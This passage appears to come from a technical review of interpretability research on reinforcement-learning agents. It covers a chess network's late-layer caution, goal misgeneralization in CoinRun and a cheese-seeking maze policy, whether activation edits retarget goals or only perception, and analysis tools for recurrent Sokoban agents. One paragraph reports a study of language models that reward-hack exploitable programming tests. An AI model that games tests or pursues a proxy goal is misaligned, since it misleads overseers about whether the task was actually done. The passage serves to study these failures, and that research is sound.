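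To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers steered the network to counteract it. For each concept, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that concept, and pushed the activations on all 64 squares along or against it. The best setting, applied after layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles that weren't used to choose the edit's strength. The same edit recovered 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Edits along random directions did much worse.

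This is strong evidence that caution suppresses many of the correct moves, but weaker evidence that the edit restores solutions the network had already found. On the general set, the edited network solved 519 additional puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. It solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, which implies that nearly half of the 519 came from the latter group. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks far more often than ordinary positions do, so a generally more aggressive network would solve more of them whether or not it had already found the solutions.

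Two further results favour the researchers' explanation. First, steering seems to do more than promote captures and checks. Concepts that track such moves do steer somewhat better, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than this relationship predicts. Second, the researchers steered at layer 2 and tracked the correct move's probability in the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered. The probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the move's gain in log odds arose in the final layer. So even when steering towards aggression is applied early, it works mainly by weakening the late override.

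### Whether the training target was at fault

The policy learned to match a search, so the search might have favored the quiet moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with its original training settings. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the most visits of any move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy would have been trained toward the correct move.

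In the forgotten puzzles, the network therefore often fails at what it was trained to do. The policy after layer 13 is closer to the search's result than the final policy is in 77.5% of these puzzles, compared with only 7.3% of solved puzzles. The last layer improves the network's play overall, and the caution it adds is presumably right in most games, but it does harm in rare positions where the best move looks reckless.

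The full engine can usually correct the mistake. It plays the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when each search is limited to eight positions, and in 99.1% when the limit is 2,048. If the search takes its policy from layer 13 instead, the eight-position figure rises to 75.3%, so the engine needs more search to find the solution because of the override.

### Why finding an algorithm doesn't predict the output

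Look-ahead can have a large causal effect and still be overruled. Suppose a network chooses between a sacrifice and a quiet move that scores 0. If look-ahead adds 3 to the sacrifice's score and a general caution about sacrifices subtracts 4, the sacrifice scores −1 and the network plays the quiet move.

| Parts of the network at work | Score of the sacrifice | Probability of the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
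| Look-ahead and caution | −1 | 27% |
| Caution only | −4 | 2% |
| Look-ahead only | 3 | 95% |

Ablating the look-ahead lowers the log odds of the sacrifice by 3, a bigger effect than most of those measured in Leela. This shows that the network looks ahead and that its output depends on doing so. The network still doesn't play the sacrifice, because the opposing term outweighs the look-ahead, so predicting the move also requires knowing the size of that term. Nobody has yet described how the weights of Leela's final layer produce the term, and the causal experiments on it cover a single network.

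The original look-ahead study couldn't have revealed the problem, since it kept only puzzles that Leela solves. That was a sensible way to find the mechanism, but it hid the cases in which the mechanism loses. A wrong move is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show that the network failed to look ahead. (Researchers have reported similar gaps between internal answers and final outputs in language models.)

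The Sokoban probes have a related limitation. If the network formed a good plan and then overruled it, that plan would count as an error in the probes' scores. Researchers could look for such cases by taking levels the agent fails, decoding the plan at every tick, and checking whether carrying out an earlier plan would have solved the level.

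## Finding what a policy is aiming at

A full account of how a network plans may not reveal what it is planning for, which could be something that merely coincided with the reward during training. Researchers who want to predict what a policy will pursue therefore look for a *represented goal*, an internal variable that specifies an outcome. Changing this variable redirects the agent's behaviour towards a different outcome.

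A represented goal is easily confused with the training reward, the critic's estimate, and an observer's description of the agent. The training reward is part of the training program, and the trained network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. The critic's estimate forecasts reward, but the policy may choose its actions without using it. An observer's description summarizes what the agent tends to do. For example, an agent that always steps right fits the description "it wants to reach the right-hand edge", even if nothing inside it represents the edge.

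### The coin at the end of the level

Agents trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, learned a different goal from the one they were rewarded for. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This was the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization.

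An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that when the coin was moved, a standard agent got it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Skill at avoiding hazards could account for the difference.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. Its value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. So the reward was for the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the policy moved right. These coincide on the training levels, where an observer would have concluded that the agent was aiming for the coin.

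More varied training largely fixes the problem. Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues define the failure formally by comparing two kinds of explanation for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did:

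$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ ranges over rewards that an agent might be pursuing, $d$ over fixed policies without a goal, and $\eta$ is the prior weight of each. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent explanation is, on average, the more probable. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy which walked to the goal's old position was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point.

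The calculation is intractable in large environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward. The definition also uses only behaviour, so it just makes an observer's description precise. Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### Reading and editing a CoinRun network

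A year earlier, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had looked inside a network that played the original game. They calculated how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the critic's estimate. If $a$ stands for the layer's activations and $F(a)$ for the value that the rest of the network computes from them, the *attribution* is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha,$$

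which divides the difference between $F(a)$ and $F(0)$ among the activations. A standard compression method then grouped the attributions into a few features. Some of these responded to coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left, and coins usually raised the estimate while hazards lowered it. The features also explained some errors. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network treated it as a coin, and its estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98%.

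To test a feature, the researchers edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received it. If $v$ is the feature's direction, the edit is equivalent to replacing each activation vector $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version of the network failed by hitting the named hazard.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
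|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Feature for enemies moving left removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits were well targeted. (Enemies can turn around, which may explain the 0.97.) But removing the buzzsaw feature caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

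The coin feature shows that such attributions can mislead about an agent's goal. It raised the critic's estimate on ordinary levels, but when other researchers later moved the coin, the same network ran past it. One reason is that the attributions explain the critic, not the policy. Another is that the coin and the end wall always appear together in training. Hilton and colleagues give a toy example in which the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the correct estimate on every training level, but a coin on its own would add 1 point in the first network and 3 in the second.

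Hilton and colleagues also proposed a *diversity hypothesis*. It holds that a network develops interpretable features for objects, say, or for visual patterns only if these vary enough in its training data, and that such variety is usually enough to produce them. CoinRun generates new arrangements of objects for each level, and the interpretable features were indeed those for objects. As a test, the researchers trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two of them judged how many of eight features in each network made sense. Averaging their judgements gives:

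| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

"Understanding RL Vision" calls its hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough, "highly unproven", because the judgements of interpretability were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a model had been trained on. Even if the hypothesis is right, a network with interpretable features may not pursue the intended goal. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varied but the coin was always next to the end wall, so training produced a network that had a recognisable coin detector but didn't pursue coins.

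### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked directly for a policy's goal. They studied a network that Langosco's team had trained to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it takes the whole maze as input. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

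In about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A regression on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the corner or to the decision square. Straight-line distance also mattered after controlling for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects the reward.

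Mini and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues several goals depending on the context. This fairly describes its behaviour, but predictable choices don't show that the network represents two goals and selects one. The network could instead be adding a pull towards the cheese to a pull up and to the right.

About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, with high activations at the cheese's position. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid, so this layer has 32,768 activations. They tested the channels in several ways:

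| Edit | Effect | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | Changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes | Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed it in 11% |
| Set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5 | Average path probability of 0.647 in 13 by 13 mazes | Worked less well far from the route to the corner |
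| Set one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1 | Average path probability of 0.695 | Still weaker than placing real cheese there |
| Subtract the "cheese vector" | Made a move towards the cheese much less likely in 100 mazes | Adding the vector had no effect |
| Add the "top-right vector" | Made a move towards the corner more likely | Subtracting the vector had no effect |

The path probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $t$ moves on the direct route to the chosen square,

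$$P = \Bigl(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Bigr)^{1/t}.$$

If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole route without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695, 2.6%, so this measure is not a success rate. The edits clearly redirect the mouse, but they only "partially control" it, as the researchers put it. Real cheese attracts the mouse more strongly than any of these edits, so they infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits they didn't find.

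The cheese vector is the difference between the network's activations on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it. The researchers subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. The top-right vector is the difference between the activations on a maze altered to open a path to the extreme top right and those on the original maze.

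A later forum post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. When channel 121 in that layer is highly active, the mouse tends to move up. If the cheese is near the corner, as in training, high activation almost always means that the route to the cheese goes up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still goes up in 95% of the mazes with high activation, but this usually isn't the way to the cheese. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, modifying this channel alone raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The post suggests that many such components each favor a direction and that the last layers add up their effects.

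### Has the edit changed the goal or the perception?

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations and the edits as retargeting the policy. The reasoning is that anything that redirects the agent when edited must be part of its goal. But the mouse would also change course if the edit had changed only the network's representation of where the cheese is.

A thermostat has the same ambiguity. It heats the room whenever $s - r > 0$, where $s$ is the temperature on the dial and $r$ is the thermometer's reading. Raising $s$ by five degrees has the same effect on the heating as lowering $r$ by five degrees. Holding ice against the thermometer therefore makes the thermostat heat the room past $s$ without changing its goal.

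Most of the evidence favours the perceptual reading. In an appendix to the maze study, subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though not in every maze. The researchers write in the appendix's heading that the subtraction "probably removes the ability to see cheese". Adding the vector does nothing, as expected if the network already registers the cheese. If adding it strengthened the drive towards cheese, some choices should have changed. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the apparent cheese, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The edit therefore seems to act before the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

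The network's structure also supports this interpretation. Convolutions pass information only a short distance per layer, as the team's earlier forum post on the maze network explains, so the activations at this depth mostly reflect the nearby part of the picture. They can mark the cheese but can hardly depend on the whole route to it. The top-right vector is open to the same doubt. Mini and colleagues suspect that it raises the priority of the corner, but it comes from a maze with an extra open path and may only reflect the presence of that path.

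One can reply that a network has no motivation beyond its mechanics, so its goal consists of the circuits that turn a sighting of cheese into steps towards it, including the 11 channels. That is reasonable, but the goal then lies in the connections after the channels, which the edits left unchanged. The difference matters for safety because blinding an agent to one object in one place doesn't change what it would do on finding the object somewhere else. The cheese vector's two-square range shows how narrow such a fix can be.

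### An experiment to separate them

In the cheese maze, the two readings predict the same behaviour, because the mouse never has a reason to avoid the cheese. To tell them apart, researchers need an agent that sometimes seeks an object and sometimes avoids it.

Researchers could train a network on mazes that contain a piece of cheese and an apple in random positions. The colour of the border shows which one earns the reward in each episode, and the agent loses points for touching the other. The mazes need loops so that the agent can walk around an object. The researchers would then look for channels that seem to hold a position, write a new position X into them, and run the agent under both border colours.

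| What the edit changes | Border calls for cheese | Border calls for the apple |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network registers the cheese (now X) | Goes to X | Goes to the apple and avoids X |
| The place the agent is to reach (now X) | Goes to X | Goes to X |
| Which object the agent is to reach (now the other one) | Goes to the apple | Goes to the cheese |

The top two rows can be distinguished by the right-hand column but not by the middle one, which is why the maze study couldn't tell them apart. Starting the agent on different sides of X would also reveal channels like 121, which push the agent in a direction without specifying a destination. An edit that changes which object the policy aims for should work in new mazes wherever the objects are. As controls, the researchers should make equally large edits to other channels and compare each result with the effect of actually moving the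 cheese or changing the border.

There may be no edit that would produce the behaviour in the lower two rows. The network might connect "cheese and blue border" directly to a movement, without a variable for the target. It would then have a goal only in the observer's sense. The false-target test suggested earlier for the Sokoban network has the same ambiguity, because a redirected plan would fit either reading.

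### What later studies add

Later work has confirmed that agents show goal misgeneralization, but has corrected one early interpretation of it. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually chose the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version and traced the behaviour to how the agents detect their target, rather than to a preference for colour. Each agent learns to find the target through one of the image's colour channels, and which channel it uses is arbitrary. For example, yellow objects appear in both the red and green channels, so an agent that relies on green would find the gem but could miss the red line.

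Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. A single score per object for each agent predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often, with 89.73% accuracy on pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape mattered more than colour in these experiments, and agents were still drawn to features from the first stage after the second. This persistence fits a guess in the forum post on channel 121 that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and never quite lost the habit.

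Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using a simple model of how each stage changes how strongly each feature attracts the agent. This is an advance in forecasting misgeneralization, but they didn't look inside the network, and consistent choices don't show that the scores exist there.

Changing the training may prevent some of these failures. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers *regret*, the gap between an agent's return and the best achievable return. If the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the coin loses little return on average but has high regret on those levels. The paper proves that a wrong goal can survive training that approximately maximises average return, but not training that approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based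 methods were more robust than ordinary randomised training, though they didn't always find the policy the theorem describes.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate mistaken beliefs from different goals. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid written as text, decoded its map of the grid from its activations, and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than a different goal. However, the decoded map accounted for the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% against 86.9%), and randomly distorted maps would be a useful control. Patching in activations from grids with the agent or goal elsewhere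 changed the model's moves only when done in all layers at once, so the decoded goal position doesn't yet provide a way to steer the model.

The closest result to an early warning is for *reward hacking*, where a model scores well on a flawed reward while failing the intended task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They measured how well the models could judge whether an answer was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it, and reason about the difference between the two. This ability appeared before sustained hacking, and scores on what they call direct probes forecast when hacking would begin and how severe it would be. However, they list these probes separately from their measurements of activations, so the forecast may not depend on the models' internals.

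None of these studies uses a network's internals to predict, before deployment, which goal it will pursue when the coin or the cheese moves. CoinRun would suit such a test because networks behave differently once the coin moves, depending on what share of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. Researchers could examine each network on ordinary levels only, commit to a prediction, and then move the coin. The prediction would have to beat one based on the training levels alone to be worth the effort.

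## Which circuit-analysis tools work on recurrent agents

Researchers developed most circuit-analysis tools on image models and transformers, which pass each input through their layers once. The DRC runs the same three layers repeatedly, and the results of earlier moves affect later ones. Most of the tools work on it, though several need changes. The sparse autoencoder, one of the most popular tools for language models, added almost nothing.

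### What recurrence changes

The DRC applies the same three layers at every tick, so a 30-move level takes 270 layers of computation. Reusing the layers leaves fewer weights to explain, but the same component can have different functions at different times.

Channel L2H27, in the top layer, has at least two roles. Taufeeque and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that it marks the agent's square on the first tick of each move, which helps other channels pick out the next action there. On the last tick, it is one of the four channels that spread the next action over the whole board, and its high activation means "left".

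Each action also depends on both the picture of the board, which enters every layer at every tick, and the hidden state, which carries over the results of earlier moves. Because a Sokoban board stays in view, the network can recompute anything that depends only on the present layout. But an agent that can no longer see a key it passed ten moves ago has to rely on its hidden state.

Finally, the agent's actions change its later inputs. If an edit alters one move, the agent sees a different board on the next, and from then on both the edit and the changed board can make the run differ from the original. Thinking steps avoid this problem because the board doesn't change during them. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained networks that could choose to wait. The penalty was 0.1 for each move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for each wait. As the penalty for waiting fell, waiting replaced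 more of the agent's circling, and the total number of steps spent on the two stayed roughly constant. This supports their view that most circling gives the network time to compute, although the share of medium levels solved also fell, from 70% to 60%.

### Probes by tick and by move

Linear probes work on recurrent agents almost unchanged, but researchers have to choose when to read the activations. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the last tick of a move and then applied them after every extra tick. A rising probe score could mean that the plan improves, or that the activations become more like those the probe was trained on. For example, a probe that relied on L2H27 at the last tick would misread it at the first.

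Training a separate probe for each tick and testing it on all the others would distinguish these explanations. If the first-tick probe does well on the first tick but the last-tick probe does badly on it, the information is already present at that tick in another form. Taufeeque and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they labelled channels automatically, using the middle tick for channels that mark the next action on the agent's square and the last tick for all other channels.

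Across moves, it helps to score predictions separately for each distance into the future. The same paper measured how well each channel predicted a movement one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. It counted a channel as long-term only if the channel predicted movements 50 steps ahead better than movements on the next step. A single score averaged over all distances would have hidden the division between short-term and long-term channels.

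### Clearing the memory once or at every step

Ablation is harder to interpret in a recurrent network because the network can rebuild what a researcher removes. A memory that holds a single number shows the problem:

$$h(t) = 0.9\,h(t-1) + x(t), \qquad h(0) = 0.$$

The table shows the memory after steps 5, 10 and 20 under different interventions, for two kinds of input. In the first, the same evidence arrives at every step ($x(t) = 1$). In the second, a cue appears only at the first step ($x(1) = 1$, then zeros).

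| Intervention | Repeated input: step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Single cue: step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 6.51 | 8.78 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Clear once, after step 4 | 1.00 | 4.69 | 8.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear before every step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only the previous input | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clearing the memory once measures how much the information stored up to that moment still matters later. With repeated input, the memory holds 3.44 after step 4. If the researcher clears it then, the amount missing shrinks to $3.44 \times 0.9^6 = 1.83$ by step 10 and to 0.64 by step 20, because new input replaces what was removed. This replacement can't happen when the agent receives only a single cue.

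Clearing the memory before every step shows what the agent can do without any memory. Suppose that with repeated input, the agent acts correctly whenever $h$ is above 3. After one clearing, it makes mistakes on steps 5, 6 and 7 and then recovers. If the researcher clears the memory before every step, the agent never acts correctly. Someone who cleared the memory only once and measured the average score over a long episode might conclude that the agent hardly uses its memory.

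The last row corresponds to the single-step ablation that Taufeeque and colleagues used on the path channels. At each step, they erased a channel's previous value, recomputed it from the previous observation, and ran the current step as usual. In the example, this replaces $h(t-1)$ with $x(t-1)$, so $h(t) = 0.9\,x(t-1) + x(t)$. The channel can't accumulate anything over several moves, but its activations stay closer to those the network produces in normal play.

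The network still solved some levels without the path channels' memory, but it solved none when the researchers averaged the whole output $h$. Unfamiliar activations probably caused some of that failure, although the two interventions also affect different sets of channels.

The gentler method can also underestimate the role of memory. Channels outside the ablated group keep their memory, and if one of them holds a copy of the same mark, it can restore the mark to the ablated group within a tick.

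### Patching across time

Activation patching works on a recurrent agent if the two runs are at the same tick and the patch includes everything that carries the information. In an LSTM, the patch may need to include both $h$ and $c$, since copying only one leaves the old contents in the other.

After applying a patch, a researcher can either let the agent keep playing, which measures the patch's total effect, or feed the network the observations recorded in the original run, regardless of the actions it now picks. In the second case, any later difference must have come through the hidden state.

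In the toy memory, replaying recorded inputs and letting the agent play on can give very different results. Suppose a patch adds 2 to $h(4)$. With recorded inputs, the difference at step 10 is $2 \times 0.9^6 = 1.06$. If the agent instead plays on, and its changed behaviour raises every input from step 5 onwards by 0.5, this adds another 2.34. The total difference is then 3.41, more than two thirds of which comes from the changed inputs. The disadvantage of recorded inputs is that the board no longer responds to the network's moves, so after a few steps the network may be in a situation it never met in training.

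A patch at a single tick can also fail even when it targets the right component, because the next tick's input and the unedited squares may overwrite it. Failure is therefore stronger evidence against the component if the patch also fails when held in place for several ticks.

Interventions generally seem harder to get right than probes. Du and Chung had AI agents study a Sokoban network. The agents could usually find concepts like those Bush and colleagues had decoded, but they struggled to turn them into effective causal interventions.

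### Following a signal through the gates

An LSTM makes it easy to see what enters each gate and harder to see what comes out. For the gate $j$ in one layer of the DRC, the computation is

$$j = \sigma\bigl(W_{je} * e + W_{jh_1} * h_{\text{below}} + W_{jh_2} * h_{\text{old}} + b_j\bigr),$$

where $e$ is the encoded picture, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the output of the layer below, $h_{\text{old}}$ is the layer's own previous output, $*$ is convolution and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Everything inside the brackets is a sum, so a researcher can divide it exactly among the channels that contributed. The gates then multiply each other, and that division no longer holds.

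When two boxes will cross the same square, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this channel contributes to the short-term channel's output gate $o$ throughout, while the channel for the first push holds $j$ down. If we ignore the old cell state, $h = o \tanh(i j)$. With invented values of $o = 0.8$ and $i = 0.9$, an input of −4 to $j$ gives $j = 0.018$ and $h = 0.01$. Once the first push is over and the input to $j$ rises to 2, $j = 0.88$ and $h = 0.53$. The signal to $o$ is the same in both cases, but ablating it before the first push would change almost nothing, so someone who measured the effect only then would miss the connection.

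Signs can also be misleading, because in the DRC both $i$ and $o$ can be negative, and two negative gates can produce a positive output. In one channel for pushes down, a planned push makes $i$, $c$ and $o$ more negative but $h$ more positive. The researchers therefore had to note the sign for each gate separately.

Ablating the gates helped them decide which paths to trace. Textbooks usually describe the cell state as an LSTM's long-term memory. But replacing $c$ with its average on the first tick of each move cost the DRC only 21.28% of its performance, and doing the same to the forget gate cost far less. Doing it to $i$, $j$ or $o$ left no levels solved. They concluded that most information passes from one move to the next through $h$ and the kernels that read it, and simplified the update to

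$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j),$$

with a constant $\mu$ in place of the old cell state. A loss of a fifth is still too large to ignore, so the simplification is better for explaining common mechanisms than for predicting every move. They found one place where the forget gate does matter, in the channels that accumulate the next action.

### Reading the weights

Recurrence makes weights more useful to study, because each kernel acts at every tick of every level. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast this with many explanations of language models, which rely on causal effects measured in one prompt and may hold only for that prompt. However, the gates determine how strongly a kernel acts at a given moment, so its weights alone don't predict its effect.

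The encoder shows when weights need some preparation first. Because it is linear, the network could mix the encoder's channels in any reversible way, undo the mixing in the next layer, and behave exactly as before. An individual encoder channel therefore needn't mean anything. What matters is the combined effect on a gate, which is a single convolution:

$$W_{oe} * (W_{E_2} * (W_{E_1} * x)) = (W_{oe} * W_{E_2} * W_{E_1}) * x.$$

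Two filters of width 4 combine into one of width 4 + 4 − 1 = 7, and adding a filter of width 3 makes it 9. The combined filter matches the originals exactly, apart from a constant term and effects at the edges of the board. The recurrent kernels of successive ticks can't combine this way because the gates come between them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Taufeeque and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on the DRC in 2024, before they had identified the path channels. They trained separate autoencoders for each layer on the 32 outputs $h$ at a single square. The dictionaries had 512 to 2,048 features, of which 4 to 16 could be active at once. They chose autoencoders that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features a person could recognise.

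Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. The table compares F1 scores for the last layer, in percent.

| What the feature marks | Single channel | Autoencoder feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 97.8 | 98.0 | Not reported |
| Boxes and targets not yet matched | 92.8 | 90.7 | Not reported |
| Targets with a box on them | 93.0 | 91.6 | Not reported |
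| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

For the four next-move features, the autoencoder did 5.9 percentage points worse on average than single channels. A linear probe on all the channels did no better than the best single channel, so there was little for the autoencoder to disentangle.

The autoencoders were also given only one square at one moment, so they could not represent a route across several squares or a mark that persists over time. The published features concern the present board and the next move, and none marks a later push. An autoencoder trained on short sequences of hidden states might do better. Ordinary autoencoders could still help in analyzing a policy that packs more information into fewer channels.

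### Fixed points and low-dimensional dynamics

Neuroscientists and physicists have long studied recurrent networks as dynamical systems, without dividing them into circuits. In 2013, David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a method that became standard. It holds the input $x$ constant and looks for states that the network's update $F$ leaves almost unchanged, by minimising

$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2.$$

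A state with $q = 0$ is a *fixed point*, and one where $q$ is small but nonzero is a *slow point*. Near a fixed point, the matrix of derivatives of $F$ determines how small disturbances evolve. Disturbances fade in directions where the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, persist where it is close to 1, and grow where it is above 1. The toy memory with $x = 1$ has a fixed point at $h = 10$ and an eigenvalue of 0.9, so a disturbance halves in about 6.6 steps.

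Fixed-point analysis doesn't require any single unit to be interpretable. In one of Sussillo and Barak's examples, a network had to remember the last sign it received on each of three inputs. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, and unstable fixed points between them that governed how the network switched from one combination to another.

Fixed-point analysis suits thinking steps because the Sokoban network's input stays constant during them. A settled plan should appear as a stable fixed point. A level with two equally good routes should have a stable point for each route and an unstable point between them, which would be another way to describe the winner-takes-all competition. The main obstacle is that every board is a different input with its own fixed points. The hidden state also contains 19,200 numbers, so picturing its dynamics requires a way to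 choose the few directions that matter.

Networks can also remember without fixed points. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) examined more than 35,000 trained recurrent networks and found two mechanisms for the same kind of memory. Some networks drifted through a region of slow points, while others followed a *limit cycle*, a repeating loop that a search for fixed points alone would miss. A small change to the task, such as adding a period after the response, could change which mechanism was more common.

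Reducing a network's activity to a few dimensions can hide parts of its geometry. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) examines networks that had to remember a sequence of inputs. When their activity was reduced to its main directions of variation, the networks seemed to store the inputs on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. But the reduced view didn't show how unevenly the surface curved, or how its geometry changed as the network retrieved a memory.

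### Memories that change direction with age

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, connect this tradition with mechanistic interpretability. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat each input after a delay of $k$ steps. If the recurrence is linear, the hidden state is

$$h_t = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W_h^{\,s}\, W_x\, x_{t-s},$$

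so an input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along the direction $W_h^{\,s} W_x$. The direction depends on the input's age as well as its content.

Suppose the state has two numbers, and each step rotates it by 90 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth. An input that starts at (1, 0) moves to (0, 0.9), (−0.81, 0), (0, −0.73) and (0.66, 0). A probe that reads the first number would detect the input when it is new, miss it a step later, and register it as a weaker new input after four steps. Sharma and colleagues call this last error *projection interference*. A probe for a remembered event therefore needs to account for how long ago the event occurred.

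The networks stored inputs in a way that limited such errors. If the output stage replaces negative values with zero, a network can hold an input for later use in any direction that would give a negative output, without changing the current output. Networks with a nonlinear recurrence stored nearly all their inputs for later use in these directions and abruptly dropped each one after using it, whereas linear networks could only let old inputs fade. Ablating a stored input therefore has no effect on the output until the step when the network needs it.

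Limited capacity led to all-or-none memory. A network with two hidden units and five input features represented all five features when there was no delay. With a one-step delay, it kept three and ignored the others, and with longer delays it eventually kept only the most important one. Networks with 100 units and 75 features showed the same basic arrangement of directions.

The theory assumes that inputs are rare and independent, and events in a game don't meet that assumption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also points out that the task requires only recall, not new computation. A planner has to do both. Still, the Sokoban network does something comparable when it moves a planned push from a long-term to a short-term channel, because the time left until the push helps determine where the network represents it.

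If a network's memories lie along mixed directions, a change of basis may make them easier to locate. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes an algorithm that finds a basis that shows where a trained network stores each variable over time.

### Recurrent language models, DreamerV3 and decision transformers

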